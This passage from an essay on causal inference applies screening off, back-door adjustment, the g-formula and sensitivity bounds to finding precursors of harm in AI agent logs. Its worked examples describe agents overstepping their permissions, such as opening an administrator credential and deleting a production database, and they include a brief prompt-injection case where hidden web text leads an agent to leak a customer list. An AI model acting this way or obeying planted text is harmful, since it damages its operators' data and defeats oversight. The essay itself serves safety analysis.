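With the broken credential as D, re-reading the log is spurious however small ε is. The two occur together in 16% of runs, and when the credential is broken, the risk of harm is 20% whether or not the agent re-reads the log. That is higher than the 13.7% risk across all runs in which the agent re-reads the log. Opening the administrator credential raises the risk in tasks with a broken credential from 20% to 40%, so the same check does not classify it as spurious unless ε exceeds 20 percentage points.

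Kleinberg and Mishra object that nothing in the theory fixes ε, and that a single D is enough to dismiss a candidate that makes a large difference in hundreds of other comparisons. The second problem can be severe. Suppose that in one task in a thousand, a script left over from an earlier job deletes the database whatever the agent does. Given the script, harm is certain with or without the administrator credential. The credential then counts as spurious, as does every other candidate that ever occurs alongside the script. The test fails because it leaves out the runs without the script, where the credential matters a great deal.

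### Averaging over background contexts

The philosopher Ellery Eells considered all the relevant factors at once. A background context K is one complete combination of them, such as "credential broken, backup present, no deadline". His average degree of causal significance weights the difference X makes in each context by how common the context is:

sum over K of P(K) · [P(H | K and X) − P(H | K and not X)].

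If we only need to hold the credential's condition fixed, re-reading the log scores 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 0 = 0, and opening the administrator credential scores 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.16. The raw gap for opening the credential is larger, at 26.7 points, because the agent opens it more often in the tasks where doing so is more dangerous. The same weighted average is also used as an adjustment formula for estimating the effects of interventions.

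Eells did not accept a positive average effect as enough for causation. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, a draft dated January 2025, quotes him calling the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Eells and Nancy Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context, a condition known as contextual unanimity. Brian Skyrms required only that it raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. John Dupré objected that if a rare gene made smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer, smoking would fail both conditions, yet no one would deny that smoking causes lung cancer. He preferred the average effect, which is also what a randomised trial measures.

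Agents probably take many steps of this kind. Running the test suite before a change prevents damage when the tests use a separate database, but causes damage when they are misconfigured to use the production database. Eells would call this a mixed cause. The interventional definition of a precursor is closer to Dupré's view, since it compares the overall harm rate when the step is forced with the rate when it is forbidden. But a company that learns only the average might forbid testing everywhere when it only needed to fix a few misconfigured projects.

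Contexts also become impractical when there are many factors. With n yes-or-no factors there are 2^n contexts, so 30 factors give more than a billion, and most will contain no runs. Weinberger points out that Cartwright's rule, which holds fixed every cause of the effect except those the candidate itself produces, is stricter than necessary to remove confounding. A factor that influences harm but has no connection with the candidate can vary freely, because it makes the effect larger in some runs than in others without biasing the average.

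### Kleinberg and Mishra's significance test

Kleinberg and Mishra avoid the explosion of contexts by holding the other candidates fixed one at a time. They write each candidate in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever c holds, e follows within 20 to 40 time steps with probability at least 0.9". A candidate can be compound, for example "a holds until b does". The procedure then runs as follows:

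1. List the candidate formulas, each with its time window.
2. Keep those that can occur, come at least one step before the effect and make it more probable than it was from the start. These are the prima facie causes.
3. For each remaining candidate c and each other candidate x, compute P(e | c and x) − P(e | not c and x), and average the results over all x.
4. Estimate from the bulk of the scores how irrelevant candidates are distributed, and keep the scores that would be very rare among them.

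The last step replaces ε with a false discovery rate, roughly the chance that a candidate with a given score is irrelevant. The suggested threshold is 0.01.

The averaging in step 3 prevents a single rival from ruling out a genuine cause, but it can also prevent a spurious cause from being ruled out. With the three candidates in the coding example, the administrator credential scores 0.39, the broken credential 0.25 and re-reading the log 0.10. Re-reading the log has no effect on anything, but its score is positive because it averages 0, with the condition of the credential held fixed, and 0.21, with the administrator credential held fixed. The ranking is still right, and Kleinberg and Mishra are careful to call the surviving candidates "significant" rather than "genuine".

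They tested the method on simulated recordings of neurons from five different networks, where the true links were known. Each data set had 100,000 firings, and the amount of random firing varied. A neuron could trigger another only between 20 and 40 time units after firing, and the algorithm was given this window. In one of the hardest networks, a branching tree in which several neurons were strongly correlated with the same targets, the algorithm found 641 prima facie causes. Only the ten true links scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, although seven false ones also had an estimated false discovery rate of zero.

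Across all the tests, 0.9% of the links the method reported were false. The figure was 51% for the Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to forecast another, and 96% for the PC algorithm, which builds a causal graph from conditional independences. Part of this advantage may come from the time window, since Kleinberg and Mishra ran the Granger test with a lag of 20 units. The task was also easier than it would be with most agent logs, because the simulated recordings included every neuron and so every common cause.

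*Inferring failure processes via causality analysis* (De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues, January 2026) applied the method to machinery to build predictive fault trees, which show how component failures combine into a system failure and include thresholds on sensor readings. The simulated plant had ten components and three sensors, and the data covered 100 simulated years, divided into 425 fault-and-repair episodes. The method recovered the true causes with precision and recall of 0.97 and inferred the exact logical rule for 90% of the state changes.

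One component fails when both of its parts have failed or when it wears out, and a high sensor reading makes both parts fail. The inferred rule wrongly required both failures and the high reading. The reading does cause the component to fail, but only through the parts, so it doesn't make that failure more likely once both parts have failed. Holding one part fixed at a time cannot reveal this, because the reading still carries information about the other part. An alarm built on the inferred rule would stay silent if both parts wore out while the reading was normal.

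De Fazio and colleagues also handle two cases that the score doesn't cover. If a rival x never occurs without the candidate, P(e | not c and x) is undefined, and they leave x out. If the candidate never overlaps with any rival, they use the raw difference P(e | c) − P(e | not c), which measures probability-raising without checking for common causes. Both cases would often arise in agent logs, because one event in an agent's run frequently makes another inevitable. If every broken credential led the agent to re-read the log, no amount of data from ordinary runs could show what happens when the credential is broken and the agent doesn't re-read the log.

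### Why later states must stay out of the test

In a sequential process there is an easy way to dismiss every early cause by mistake. If s is the full state at one step and s′ the full state at the next, then by the definition of a full state

P(H | s and s′) = P(H | s′) = V(s′).

A later full state screens off every earlier state in the run from any harm still to come. An analyst who held later full states fixed would therefore conclude that only the last step before the harm mattered.

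Suppose the coding agent deletes the database by sending a delete command, which always works. The chance of deletion is 100% if it sends the command and zero if it doesn't, whether or not it opened the administrator credential. The command therefore screens off the credential completely, even though the deletion would not have happened without that credential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is why Reichenbach allowed only earlier or simultaneous events to screen off a candidate cause.

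Holding a later event fixed can still show whether the candidate matters by some route that avoids that event, though this is a different question. The broken credential does matter by such a route, because among runs in which the agent has opened the administrator credential, the deletion rate is still 40% with a broken credential and 10% with a working one.

So the analyst should hold fixed only what precedes the candidate. If the records contain full states, the state immediately before the candidate is enough, because it screens off everything earlier. The analyst should also check other events at the same step. For example, one command might both print a warning and open a connection to the production server. The warning would then predict harm only because of the connection, and holding the earlier state fixed would not show this.

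### Forks, chains and colliders

Three small causal patterns explain when holding a factor Z fixed removes an association and when it creates one:

| Pattern | Example | X and H before Z is fixed | X and H with Z fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork: X ← Z → H | A broken credential leads to a re-read log and to a deletion | Associated | Independent |
| Chain: X → Z → H | Opening the administrator credential leads to a delete command, which deletes the database | Associated | Independent |
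| Collider: X → Z ← H | A re-read log and a deletion each put a run in the review queue | Independent, if nothing else links them | Associated |

Z can screen off an earlier event from the harm either as a common cause of both (a fork) or as a mediator between them (a chain), so the probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two structures. Telling them apart requires knowing the order of events or something else about the process. An analysis should hold Z fixed if it is a common cause, but not if it is a mediator.

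The collider is less intuitive. In Weinberger's example, restaurants become popular for either good food or a good view. Even if food and view are unrelated across all restaurants, they are negatively associated among popular ones, because a popular restaurant with a poor view probably has good food.

Companies create colliders whenever they keep only flagged runs. Suppose the coding agent's owner stores a run only if the agent re-read the log or deleted the database. The archive holds 2,400 runs in which the agent re-read the log, of which 328 ended in a deletion, and 152 runs in which it did not, all of which ended in a deletion. Re-reading the log now appears to cut the risk of deletion from 100% to 13.7%. Splitting the archive by whether the credential was broken does not help, since the deletion rate without re-reading is still 100% in both groups, while the rate with re-reading is 20%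 for broken credentials and 1% for working ones. The credential screens off re-reading from deletion in the full set of runs but not in the archive. To avoid this, the company can also store a random sample of unflagged runs and weight them to match their true share of all runs.

Pearl's general rule is that two variables are independent given a set of fixed factors if the set blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. The set blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a fork or chain on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

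This rule also implies an exception to the advice about timing, because a collider can precede the candidate. Suppose a support system marks a task as urgent if the customer writes impatiently or if production is unstable. Impatient messages lead the agent to skip its tests, and unstable production leads to data loss. Among urgent tasks, impatience and instability are negatively associated, so skipped tests will look safer than they are. Holding only the urgent mark fixed therefore biases the comparison, even though the mark comes before the skipped tests. Holding the instability fixed as well removes this bias.

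### Common causes to look for in agent runs

Task difficulty is an obvious candidate for a common cause. An agent migrating an old, undocumented system will request more permissions and break more things than one fixing a typo, even if the permissions do no harm. In that case, the logs would show a strong association between permission requests and harm across tasks, but a weak one among repeated runs of the same task. In *SafetyDrift*, task type had a related effect, helping to make "mild" states look riskier than "critical" ones. Those experiments averaged about nine runs per task, which is too few to compare runs within a task unless harm is frequent.

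A planted instruction is text that an attacker puts where the agent will read it. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell the agent to install a small program and then email the customer list to an outside address. Installing the program would predict the leak, but blocking the installation would not stop the email. The source is usually visible in the log, because the text arrives in a tool's output before either action. The agent will have read the same document in each of the suspicious runs, and its commands will often repeat the document's wording. Comparing runs in which the agent reads the page with runs in which it reads a clean copy separates the effect of the text from the effect of the task.

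A common cause in memory is harder to spot because it may originate outside the run. After one session, an agent might record in memory that the staging database is disposable. Weeks later, after an engineer has reused that database for live data, the agent reads the note, skips the backup and wipes the data. Skipped backups would then be correlated with lost data, although some of those losses would have been recoverable and others not. The correlation would begin on the date of the note and appear only in runs that loaded it. The log of a single run therefore fully describes the run's starting state only if it includes the contents of the memory.

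A disposition of the trained model, such as a tendency to finish the task regardless of the consequences, cannot create an association within that model's logs if it is the same in every run, because a common cause has to vary. It can create one when an analyst pools logs from models that differ in that disposition. Suppose one version skips confirmation in 30% of runs and causes harm in 5%, while another skips it in 5% and causes harm in 0.5%, and that skipping and harm are independent within each version. In a pool with equal numbers of runs from each, harm follows 4.4% of skipped confirmations and 2.4% of other runs. Analysing each version separately removes this difference. To allow this, the logs must record the version and the company's standing instructions to the model, which can change its behaviour as much as retraining.

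The broken credential is a hidden state of the environment, and the credential mismatch at PocketOS is similar. The agent's search for another access token may have been a necessary step towards the deletion at PocketOS, so the mismatch need not have been a common cause in the strict sense. An analyst studying many such runs would still have to check for a common cause.

Logs usually record traces of hidden states rather than the states themselves, and adjusting for a trace removes only part of the association that a hidden state creates. Suppose the company cannot see whether the agent's credential is broken, but the log contains an authentication error in 90% of tasks with a broken credential and 10% of tasks with a working one. Among runs with the error, the deletion rate is 19.0% when the agent has re-read the log and 7.3% when it has not. Among runs without the error, the rates are 4.5%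 and 1.1%. Averaged over all runs, the gap is 5.5 points, down from 11.7 before adjusting for the error. Adjusting for a trace that is 90% accurate removes only about half of a wholly spurious association, and the company cannot tell from these figures that the other half is also spurious.

### Can screening off replace intervention?

Some philosophers have hoped that screening off, applied to enough factors, would make causal assumptions unnecessary. I. J. Good and Suppes defined a cause as an earlier factor that stays associated with the effect when any set of still earlier factors is held fixed. Later writers dropped the requirement that causes come earlier and held that causal order is just the pattern of associations among a rich enough set of quantities. On this view, omitting a common cause can lead to a mistaken causal order, but that is no objection in principle, because adding the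 common cause to the set would expose the mistake.

Papineau (2025), who once defended this view, gives a compact version of it in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*. A causes B if and only if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. This assumes that every quantity has some independent source of variation. Suppose the coding agent sometimes receives a reminder, at random, to check its log. The reminder is correlated with re-reading but not with deletion, so the definition correctly implies that re-reading does not cause deletion. But it succeeds here because the random reminder is in effect a small experiment, with chance variation taking the place of an intervention.

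Cartwright objected in 1979 that causal conclusions need causal premises. The analyst must hold fixed the other causes of harm but not the effects of the candidate, which requires already knowing some causes and effects. Weinberger accepts this for most purposes but thinks the matter is less settled than philosophers commonly presume, and says Wolfgang Spohn's reductive theory deserves further study.

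In a decision process, one can hold the whole preceding full state fixed without asking what caused what, but this does not answer the objection, because a full state is defined only in terms of prediction. For example, brief network faults might strike at random, each making the agent retry a write and also corrupting that write. If the records omit the faults, the recorded states can still be complete for prediction, because past faults carry no information about future ones. Retries would then be correlated with corruption without causing it, even with the recorded state held fixed. To rule this out, the analyst has to make the causal assumption that nothing outside the recorded state influences both the agent's action and what follows.

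Papineau now rejects the reductive programme for other reasons. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated with no causal link between them. (A feature of an agent's runs and its harm rate can also both drift upwards over several months, so it helps to compare runs from the same week.) Selecting on a collider also produces correlations without a causal link. His main argument uses an example from Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots as well. If the two influences cancelled exactly, pills and clots would be uncorrelated, although the pills would still be causing some clots and preventing others. Exact cancellation is very unlikely but possible, so causation cannot consist in correlations. He proposes instead that causes are the earlier terms in a system of directed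 laws whose random inputs are independent.

This argument matters more for the nature of causation than for precursors. If a company added a safeguard that exactly offset the danger of opening the administrator credential, forcing the agent to open it would leave the harm rate unchanged, because the safeguard would still act. Opening the credential would then meet neither definition of a precursor. The danger would return if someone removed the safeguard, which is another reason to repeat the assessment when the system changes.

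Weinberger argues that the long debate over whether causes must raise probabilities was a distraction. The theorists lacked a general account of confounding, so they treated variation between contexts as if it were confounding. Eells, for instance, presented the demand for unanimity as a way to control for spurious correlation. Causal graphs separate the two problems. The arrows determine which factors to hold fixed, and the data then show whether the effect is positive, negative or mixed. If exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 points in the quarter of people with a family history and by 10 points in the rest, the average effect is 12.5 points. An unconfounded study can estimate this average without measuring family history.

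Given the right graph, recorded runs can sometimes show what an intervention would do. Papineau agrees that the relevant correlations are those that remain when the other causes of the result are held fixed, and that raw correlations are adequate for prediction but not for choice. He and Cartwright still disagree about where the graph comes from, and Cartwright seems to be right for anyone working from logs. In the coding example, the noisy error code left a spurious gap of 5.5 points that looks exactly like a small real effect.

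Common causes are easier to account for in agents built on language models than in patients or power plants. The model chooses each action from its context, its trained weights and a random draw, so a hidden state of the environment can affect the choice only through the context. If the company records the complete context and the model version, it has therefore recorded every common cause of the action and the harm. It knows this from how the system is built, without relying on correlations. When two runs of the same model version have identical contexts but different next actions, the actions differ only because of the random draw, just as random assignment determines which treatment a patient receives in a trial. This covers the agent's actions but not events in the environment, such as the credential breaking, whose causes lie outside the model. Long contexts also almost never repeat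 by chance, so the company generally has to restart the agent from a recorded step to get two runs with the same context.

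## Estimating the effect of an intervention from recorded runs

An analyst who can't experiment on an agent may still be able to estimate P(H | do(X)) from recorded runs. In a decision process, the observed frequency P(H | X) is the right estimate when X is a full state at a fixed step and the policy depends only on that state.

### When seeing a state equals setting it

Under a fixed policy π, the probability of a complete run is a product with one factor for each state and each action:

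P(s1) · π(a1 | s1) · P(s2 | s1, a1) · π(a2 | s2) · P(s3 | s2, a2) · …

Let s be a state at step t in which no harm has happened yet. To find the probability of later harm after *seeing* s, the analyst adds up the products for all runs that pass through s at step t and end in harm, then divides by the probability of being in s at step t. The factors up to step t add up to that same probability, so they cancel. To find the probability after *setting* s, the analyst deletes the factor that normally produces the state at step t and puts s in its place. The remaining earlier factors add up to 1. Both calculations leave only the factors from step t onwards, so

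P(later harm | s at step t) = P(later harm | do(s at step t)) = V(s).

The step has to be fixed because V(s) can depend on how much time is left. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) accordingly defines the value of a language-model agent's history as the agent's chance of success from that point with its remaining step budget.

Some robot policies meet these conditions. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, uses only the current image and the instruction. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) points out that the recorded state of the simulator therefore determines the policy's future, however the robot reached that state. The policy must also be the same in the recorded and restarted runs. In the recorded runs, the robot always took the model's most probable action, but the researchers sampled actions at random when they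 restarted from recorded states, since otherwise every restart would have repeated the original run. Their values are therefore for the sampling policy and may differ from those of the policy that made the recordings.

The derivation also assumes that each factor describes a mechanism that keeps working after the intervention. A state can be complete for prediction without meeting this requirement. Suppose a status file always shows correctly whether a disk is failing. Knowing the past does not improve predictions made from the file's contents. But editing the file does not repair the disk, so the state has to include the disk itself.

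For actions, the equality also needs the causal assumption from the previous section, that nothing outside s influences both the action and what follows. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst can't check this from the logs, even with more data of the same kind. For any decision process of the standard form, they construct another with the same observed probabilities for the next state and reward, but different probabilities when someone sets the action. In their worked example, actions have no effect on anything in the second process. They do have effects in the original, and an agent that treats the observed probabilities as effects learns to choose the wrong action in every state.

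### Memory, hidden state and features

The equality fails when the analyst's description of the state omits something, call it W, that influences both whether a run reaches s and what happens afterwards. If W is already in place before s, then

P(H | s) = sum over w of P(w | s) · P(H | s, w),

P(H | do(s)) = sum over w of P(w) · P(H | s, w).

Only the weights differ. Observing s changes how likely each value of W is, whereas setting s leaves W as it was. This can happen in several ways:

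- **The policy has memory.** Suppose half of all runs begin with a note in the agent's memory that the database is live. With the note, the agent leaves a migration half finished in 20% of runs, and harm follows in 5% of those. Without it, the figures are 60% and 25%. Among runs with a half-finished migration, 20% end in harm. If someone put every run into that state and left the memories alone, 15% would.
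- **Part of the state is hidden.** If the logs don't record whether the coding agent's credential is broken, "log re-read" looks like a state with a 13.7% risk. Forcing the agent to re-read the log gives 4.8%.
- **A feature replaces the full state.** The analyst may have recorded everything and still lose the equality by grouping different states together. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage medical treatment in which no unmeasured confounding exists as long as the analysis includes the patient's condition. When they leave the condition out, the assumption fails, although nothing about the patients or the doctors has changed.

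A second problem with features is that forcing one does not specify which full state the run should be in afterwards. For example, when an agent opens an administrator credential, its own credential may be working or broken, and the risk differs by a factor of four between the two cases.

For an agent built on a language model, memory can be accounted for by including the whole context in the state. The state must also include the environment, because the context may not show that a credential is broken or that a colleague has just changed the database. Given the same model, context, environment and remaining budget, observing is once again equivalent to intervening.

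Exact contexts rarely recur in logs. If an agent has ten equally likely ways to word each step, a twelve-step run has 10^12 possible contexts. A logged context will usually appear only once, so the analyst has a single outcome from which to estimate its harm value. Grouping contexts gives larger samples, but it replaces full states with features, which reintroduces confounding.

### Two credentials and the choice of contrast

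Even when observing the agent in s and placing it there give the same result, V(s) does not measure how much harm the agent would avoid by staying out of s, because that depends on what it does instead.

Take another constructed case. An agent enters a dangerous phase in 20% of runs. It then uses credential A or credential B with equal chance, and either one leads to harm half the time. Harm never happens otherwise. Overall, P(H) = 0.2 · 0.5 = 10%, while P(H | A) = 50%. Suppose that "has just used A" is a full state, so that 50% is also the probability of harm after setting it. The effect of blocking A is still open:

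| Company's action | Agent's response | Runs that end in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | Uses A or B | 10% |
| Blocks A | Turns to B | 10% |
| Blocks A | Stops if it would have used A | 5% |
| Blocks both | Stops | 0% |

A is a strong precursor by the probability-raising test, because harm occurs in 50% of runs with A and 5.6% of runs without it. But blocking A may prevent half the harm or none of it. Logs from normal operation can't show which, because they include runs in which the agent chose B but none in which it would have chosen A and was blocked.

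The size of a change in value also depends on what the step is compared with. *Executable Prefix Values* measures the damage done at a step by how far the chance of success drops there. The value before the step is an average over everything the agent might do next, so the drop compares the step with the agent's own typical behaviour. In the two-credential case, the drop is zero when the agent uses A, because the chance of harm was already 50% once the dangerous phase began. Compared with stopping, however, using A adds 50 percentage points of risk. The paper also defines a restart value, the agent's chance of success if it began the task again. A supervisor that can restart the agent should compare the current value with the restart value.

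### Back-door adjustment

When an analyst has recorded the common causes, the weights in the two formulas for W suggest a correction. One keeps the harm rates within each group and replaces the weights among runs with X by the weights among all runs:

P(H | do(X)) = sum over z of P(H | X, z) · P(z).

This is Pearl's back-door adjustment, named for the paths between X and H that begin with an arrow into X. One example is the path from re-reading the log back to the broken credential and on to the deletion. The factors Z must block every back-door path and must not include any effect of X.

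For the administrator credential (C), the factor to hold fixed is the agent's own credential. Of the 1,800 runs with C, 1,000 have a broken credential and 400 of these end in a deletion. The other 800 have a working credential and end in 80 deletions. The observed rate is therefore 480 / 1,800 = 26.7%. If the agent opened the administrator credential in every task, only a fifth of tasks would have a broken credential instead of five ninths, so

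P(H | do(C)) = 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 16%.

Without C no deletion happens, so P(H | do(not C)) = 0. The administrator credential is therefore an interventional precursor with an effect of 16 percentage points, equal to Eells's average in the previous section.

The 26.7% is the correct figure for the share of runs a ban would save among those where the agent opens the credential on its own, since the ban would prevent every deletion in those runs. A company considering a ban needs this number, or the 4.8% overall deletion rate, which the ban would reduce to zero. The 16% is the deletion rate if the agent opened the credential in every run, which no company is likely to want.

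An equivalent calculation weights runs instead of groups. The analyst divides each run with C by the probability that the agent would open the credential in that situation, known as the propensity. Runs with a broken credential count double (1 / 0.5) and runs with a working one count ten times (1 / 0.1), giving

400 · 2 + 80 · 10 = 1,600 deletions in 10,000 tasks.

Bareinboim and colleagues explain that inverse propensity weighting requires every propensity to be above zero. If the agent never opened the administrator credential when its own credential worked, no recorded run would show how dangerous doing so was.

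When an intervention covers several steps, the propensities multiply. If it forces ten choices, each of which the agent makes half the time, only about one recorded run in a thousand follows the whole sequence, and each run that does gets a weight of 2^10 = 1,024.

Weighting suits language-model agents because a company can estimate the propensity directly. It can have the same model generate the next step many times from a recorded context, without executing the results, and count how often the model opens the credential. The analyst then doesn't need to group contexts, or to know whether the credential was broken, since its condition can influence the model's choice only through the context. Weighting is less reliable for rare actions, because an action with a propensity of 0.1% gets a weight of 1,000 and a few runs can then dominate the estimate.

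### Confounders that change during a run

Adjusting for a fixed list of factors can give a wrong estimate when an earlier action affects something that influences a later action. Suppose, in a separate example, that an agent edits a live configuration file by hand in half its runs. An error message appears in 60% of runs with an edit and 20% of runs without one. The agent restarts the service in 80% of runs with an error and 20% of runs without one. When there is an error, an outage follows 20% of the time after a restart and 30% of the time without a restart. When there is no error, the outage rate is 2% with or without a restart.

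The error message is a common cause of the restart and the outage, so the analyst should hold it fixed when assessing restarts. The analyst should not hold it fixed when assessing edits, because it is a mediator between the edit and the outage, and edits look harmless among runs with the same error status and restart decision.

James Robins's g-formula, which comes from epidemiology, handles both roles. It goes through the run in order and lets each changing factor respond to the actions before it. Writing a for the choice about editing, l for the presence or absence of an error and b for the choice about restarting, the formula here is

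P(H | do(a, b)) = sum over l of P(l | a) · P(H | a, l, b).

If the company forces the agent to edit the file and restart the service, the outage rate is 0.6 · 0.20 + 0.4 · 0.02 = 12.8%. The results with an edit are these:

| After an edit | Agent restarts | Agent does not restart |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outage rate | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Outage rate if both choices are forced | 12.8% | 18.8% |

Restarting reduces outages, but the recorded runs with a restart have a higher outage rate because the agent restarts mostly when something is already wrong. When a restart is forced in every run, editing the file raises the outage rate from 5.6% to 12.8%. An analyst who held the error fixed would have missed this increase.

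For a longer run, the g-formula gains a factor for each new observation, which is the probability of that observation given everything before it. The formula requires that, at every step, the recorded history contain everything that influences both the next action and later events. Bareinboim and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions. The history the analyst uses must include all recorded causes of the action, and any remaining randomness in the action must be independent of randomness elsewhere in the system. A language model's sampling satisfies the second condition by design, but a human operator's choices may not.

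In practice, the probability of each new observation is hard to estimate. Tool outputs and web pages vary too much for simple counting to work, so the analyst needs a model of the environment, and errors in that model can accumulate from step to step.

### When the common cause is missing from the logs

Reinforcement-learning researchers study missing common causes as confounded Markov decision processes. In the version that *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, an unrecorded factor at each step influences the action, the reward and the next state. Such factors commonly arise because whoever made the recorded decisions had information that the learner lacks, according to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026). If a company shortens its agent's logs before analysing them, the analyst likewise lacks information that the agent acted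 on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that computing a policy's value in such a process requires the transition probabilities under intervention, not the observed ones. The logs don't determine that value unless the analyst adds assumptions or further variables, according to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026).

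Without such assumptions one can still calculate bounds. In runs where the agent re-read the log anyway, forcing it to do so changes nothing. These runs contribute 328 deletions in 10,000 tasks, or 3.3%. In the other 76% of runs, nobody knows what forcing would have done, so any outcome is possible:

3.3% ≤ P(H | do(R)) ≤ 79.3%.

The same reasoning puts P(H | do(not R)) between 1.5% and 25.5%. The true values of P(H | do(R)) and P(H | do(not R)) are both 4.8%, which lies within both ranges. From these bounds, the effect of re-reading could be anything from −22.2 to +77.8 percentage points. The range for an effect calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so these bounds alone can never establish that something is an interventional precursor.

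Knowing one fact about the system can change that. If the company knows from its permission settings that nobody can delete the database without the administrator credential, then P(H | do(not C)) is zero. The lower bound on P(H | do(C)) is 4.8%, so forcing the credential raises the risk by at least 4.8 percentage points, even if the analyst knows nothing about broken credentials.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) traces such bounds to Robins, Charles Manski and Pearl, and applies them to the agent's own choices. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients in its current setting. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level. An observer who knows everything the system has done so far can conclude only that the advantage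 the system expects from one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will prefer. This matters for precursors because a company that changes an agent's situation may also change what the agent chooses to do, as with the agent that turns to B when it can't use A.

#### The E-value and other sensitivity analyses

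Another approach is to ask how strong a hidden common cause would need to be. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio RR above 1:

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)).

For the re-read log, RR = 13.67% / 2.0% = 6.83, so E = 13.1. A hidden factor linked equally strongly to re-reading and to deletion would need a risk ratio of at least 13.1 with each to explain the entire association. One of these risk ratios could be lower if the other were higher.

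In a study of diet or medication, 13.1 would be reassuring, because hidden factors of that strength are rare. Here the association is entirely spurious. A broken credential is 12.7 times as common among runs with a re-read log as among the others, and it makes deletion 20 times as likely. Two links with ratios a and b can together produce a risk ratio of up to

a · b / (a + b − 1),

which comes to 8.0 for these links and so exceeds the observed 6.83. Software faults often change an agent's behaviour and its prospects this drastically. An E-value that would satisfy an epidemiologist should therefore not satisfy someone who works with agent logs.

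The formula can also start from an assumed limit on hidden confounding. If an engineer is confident that no hidden factor has links stronger than 5, the largest spurious ratio is 25 / 9 = 2.78, and re-reading would still multiply the risk by at least 6.83 / 2.78 = 2.5. That conclusion is false in the example because the engineer's limit is wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general procedure for policies. The analyst sets a limit on hidden confounding and computes the range of values the policy could have if that limit holds. If the range is narrow, the analyst trusts the estimate; if it is wide, the analyst should collect more data first.

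#### Using traces of the hidden cause

A trace of the hidden factor can be more useful than the adjustment in the previous section suggested. There, holding the authentication error fixed removed only about half of the spurious gap. But if the company knows how often the error appears with a broken credential (90%) and with a working one (10%), it can work backwards. Among the 328 deletions after a re-read log, 288.8 would be expected to come with an error message. Let u be the unknown number with a broken credential. Then

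0.9 · u + 0.1 · (328 − u) = 288.8,

and so u = 320, which is the correct number. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the full table, and the back-door adjustment then gives 4.8% whether or not the agent re-reads the log.

The method requires that the error message depend only on the credential, and that it appear at different rates for broken and working ones. If it appeared equally often for both, u would drop out of the equation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) estimates rewards from recorded states, actions and rewards when the context behind the decisions is hidden. Its method requires a condition of this kind for its traces, called invertibility. Methods in this family generally use two different traces, so the analyst needn't know the error rates in advance. Whether agent logs contain suitable pairs is an open question.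 Two error messages from the same tool would probably not qualify, because they tend to fail together.

### NASA's search for precursors in flight data

Aviation researchers faced similar problems with recorded flights. In *Discovery of Precursors to Adverse Events using Time Series Data* (2016), Janakiraman, Matthews and Oza presented ADOPT, an algorithm developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. They define a precursor as an inferior decision made before an adverse event and associated with a higher likelihood of it. This definition combines an association with a comparison, because a decision can only be inferior to some alternative.

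ADOPT treats flights without the adverse event as the work of an expert and flights with it as the work of a non-expert. It then proceeds in three stages:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, instead of learning behaviour from a reward. ADOPT looks for a reward function under which the expert's flights score as far above the others as possible.
2. From the expert's flights, it estimates the value V of each state, meaning the total reward that the expert would collect from there on.
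3. At each moment of a flight under investigation, it takes the next states that the aircraft could have reached, finds the one with the highest value, and subtracts the value of the state the aircraft actually reached.

The difference is the loss in expected utility,

loss at step k = V(best reachable next state) − V(actual next state).

The precursor index is a weighted average of this loss and a term for low immediate reward. ADOPT reports a precursor wherever the index exceeds a chosen threshold.

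The researchers applied the method to go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and circles back for another attempt. They used about 500 flights with a go-around and 500 without, all to Dallas/Fort Worth, with 41 variables such as speed, altitude, weather and distance to other aircraft. They examined four other flights, which a former airline captain reviewed independently. In one, the crew went around because the aircraft was too fast. The index rose between 160 and 130 seconds before the go-around and again about 50 seconds before it. In another, the aircraft was catching up with one ahead, and the index was high from 270 to 210 seconds before the go-around. The captain agreed with both findings.

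A third flight was too fast or too high from about 800 to 300 seconds before touchdown, but the crew corrected this and landed normally. The index rose and then fell. Janakiraman and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that count how often a pattern precedes the event, since those methods treat a corrected danger as a false alarm. In the fourth flight, the index stayed below the threshold. With only four flights and no independent list of true precursors, the researchers reported only qualitative results.

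ADOPT's contrast is not yet causal, as applying its first stage to the coding agent shows. Suppose re-reading the log is the only feature. The agent re-reads it in 68% of runs that end in a deletion and 22% of the others. To give the "expert" runs the highest relative score, the algorithm assigns re-reading the lowest reward it allows. Every run in which the agent re-reads the log then shows a loss of utility, as if not re-reading it would have been better.

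For the loss to measure the effect of a decision, several things would have to hold:

- The recorded state would have to include everything that influenced both the crew's choices and the outcome. Otherwise, a state that other aircraft reached from apparently the same position may have been unavailable to this crew.
- The alternatives would have to be things the crew could do. ADOPT can treat any change of state as an action, so a gust of wind or the position of another aircraft can count as an inferior decision.
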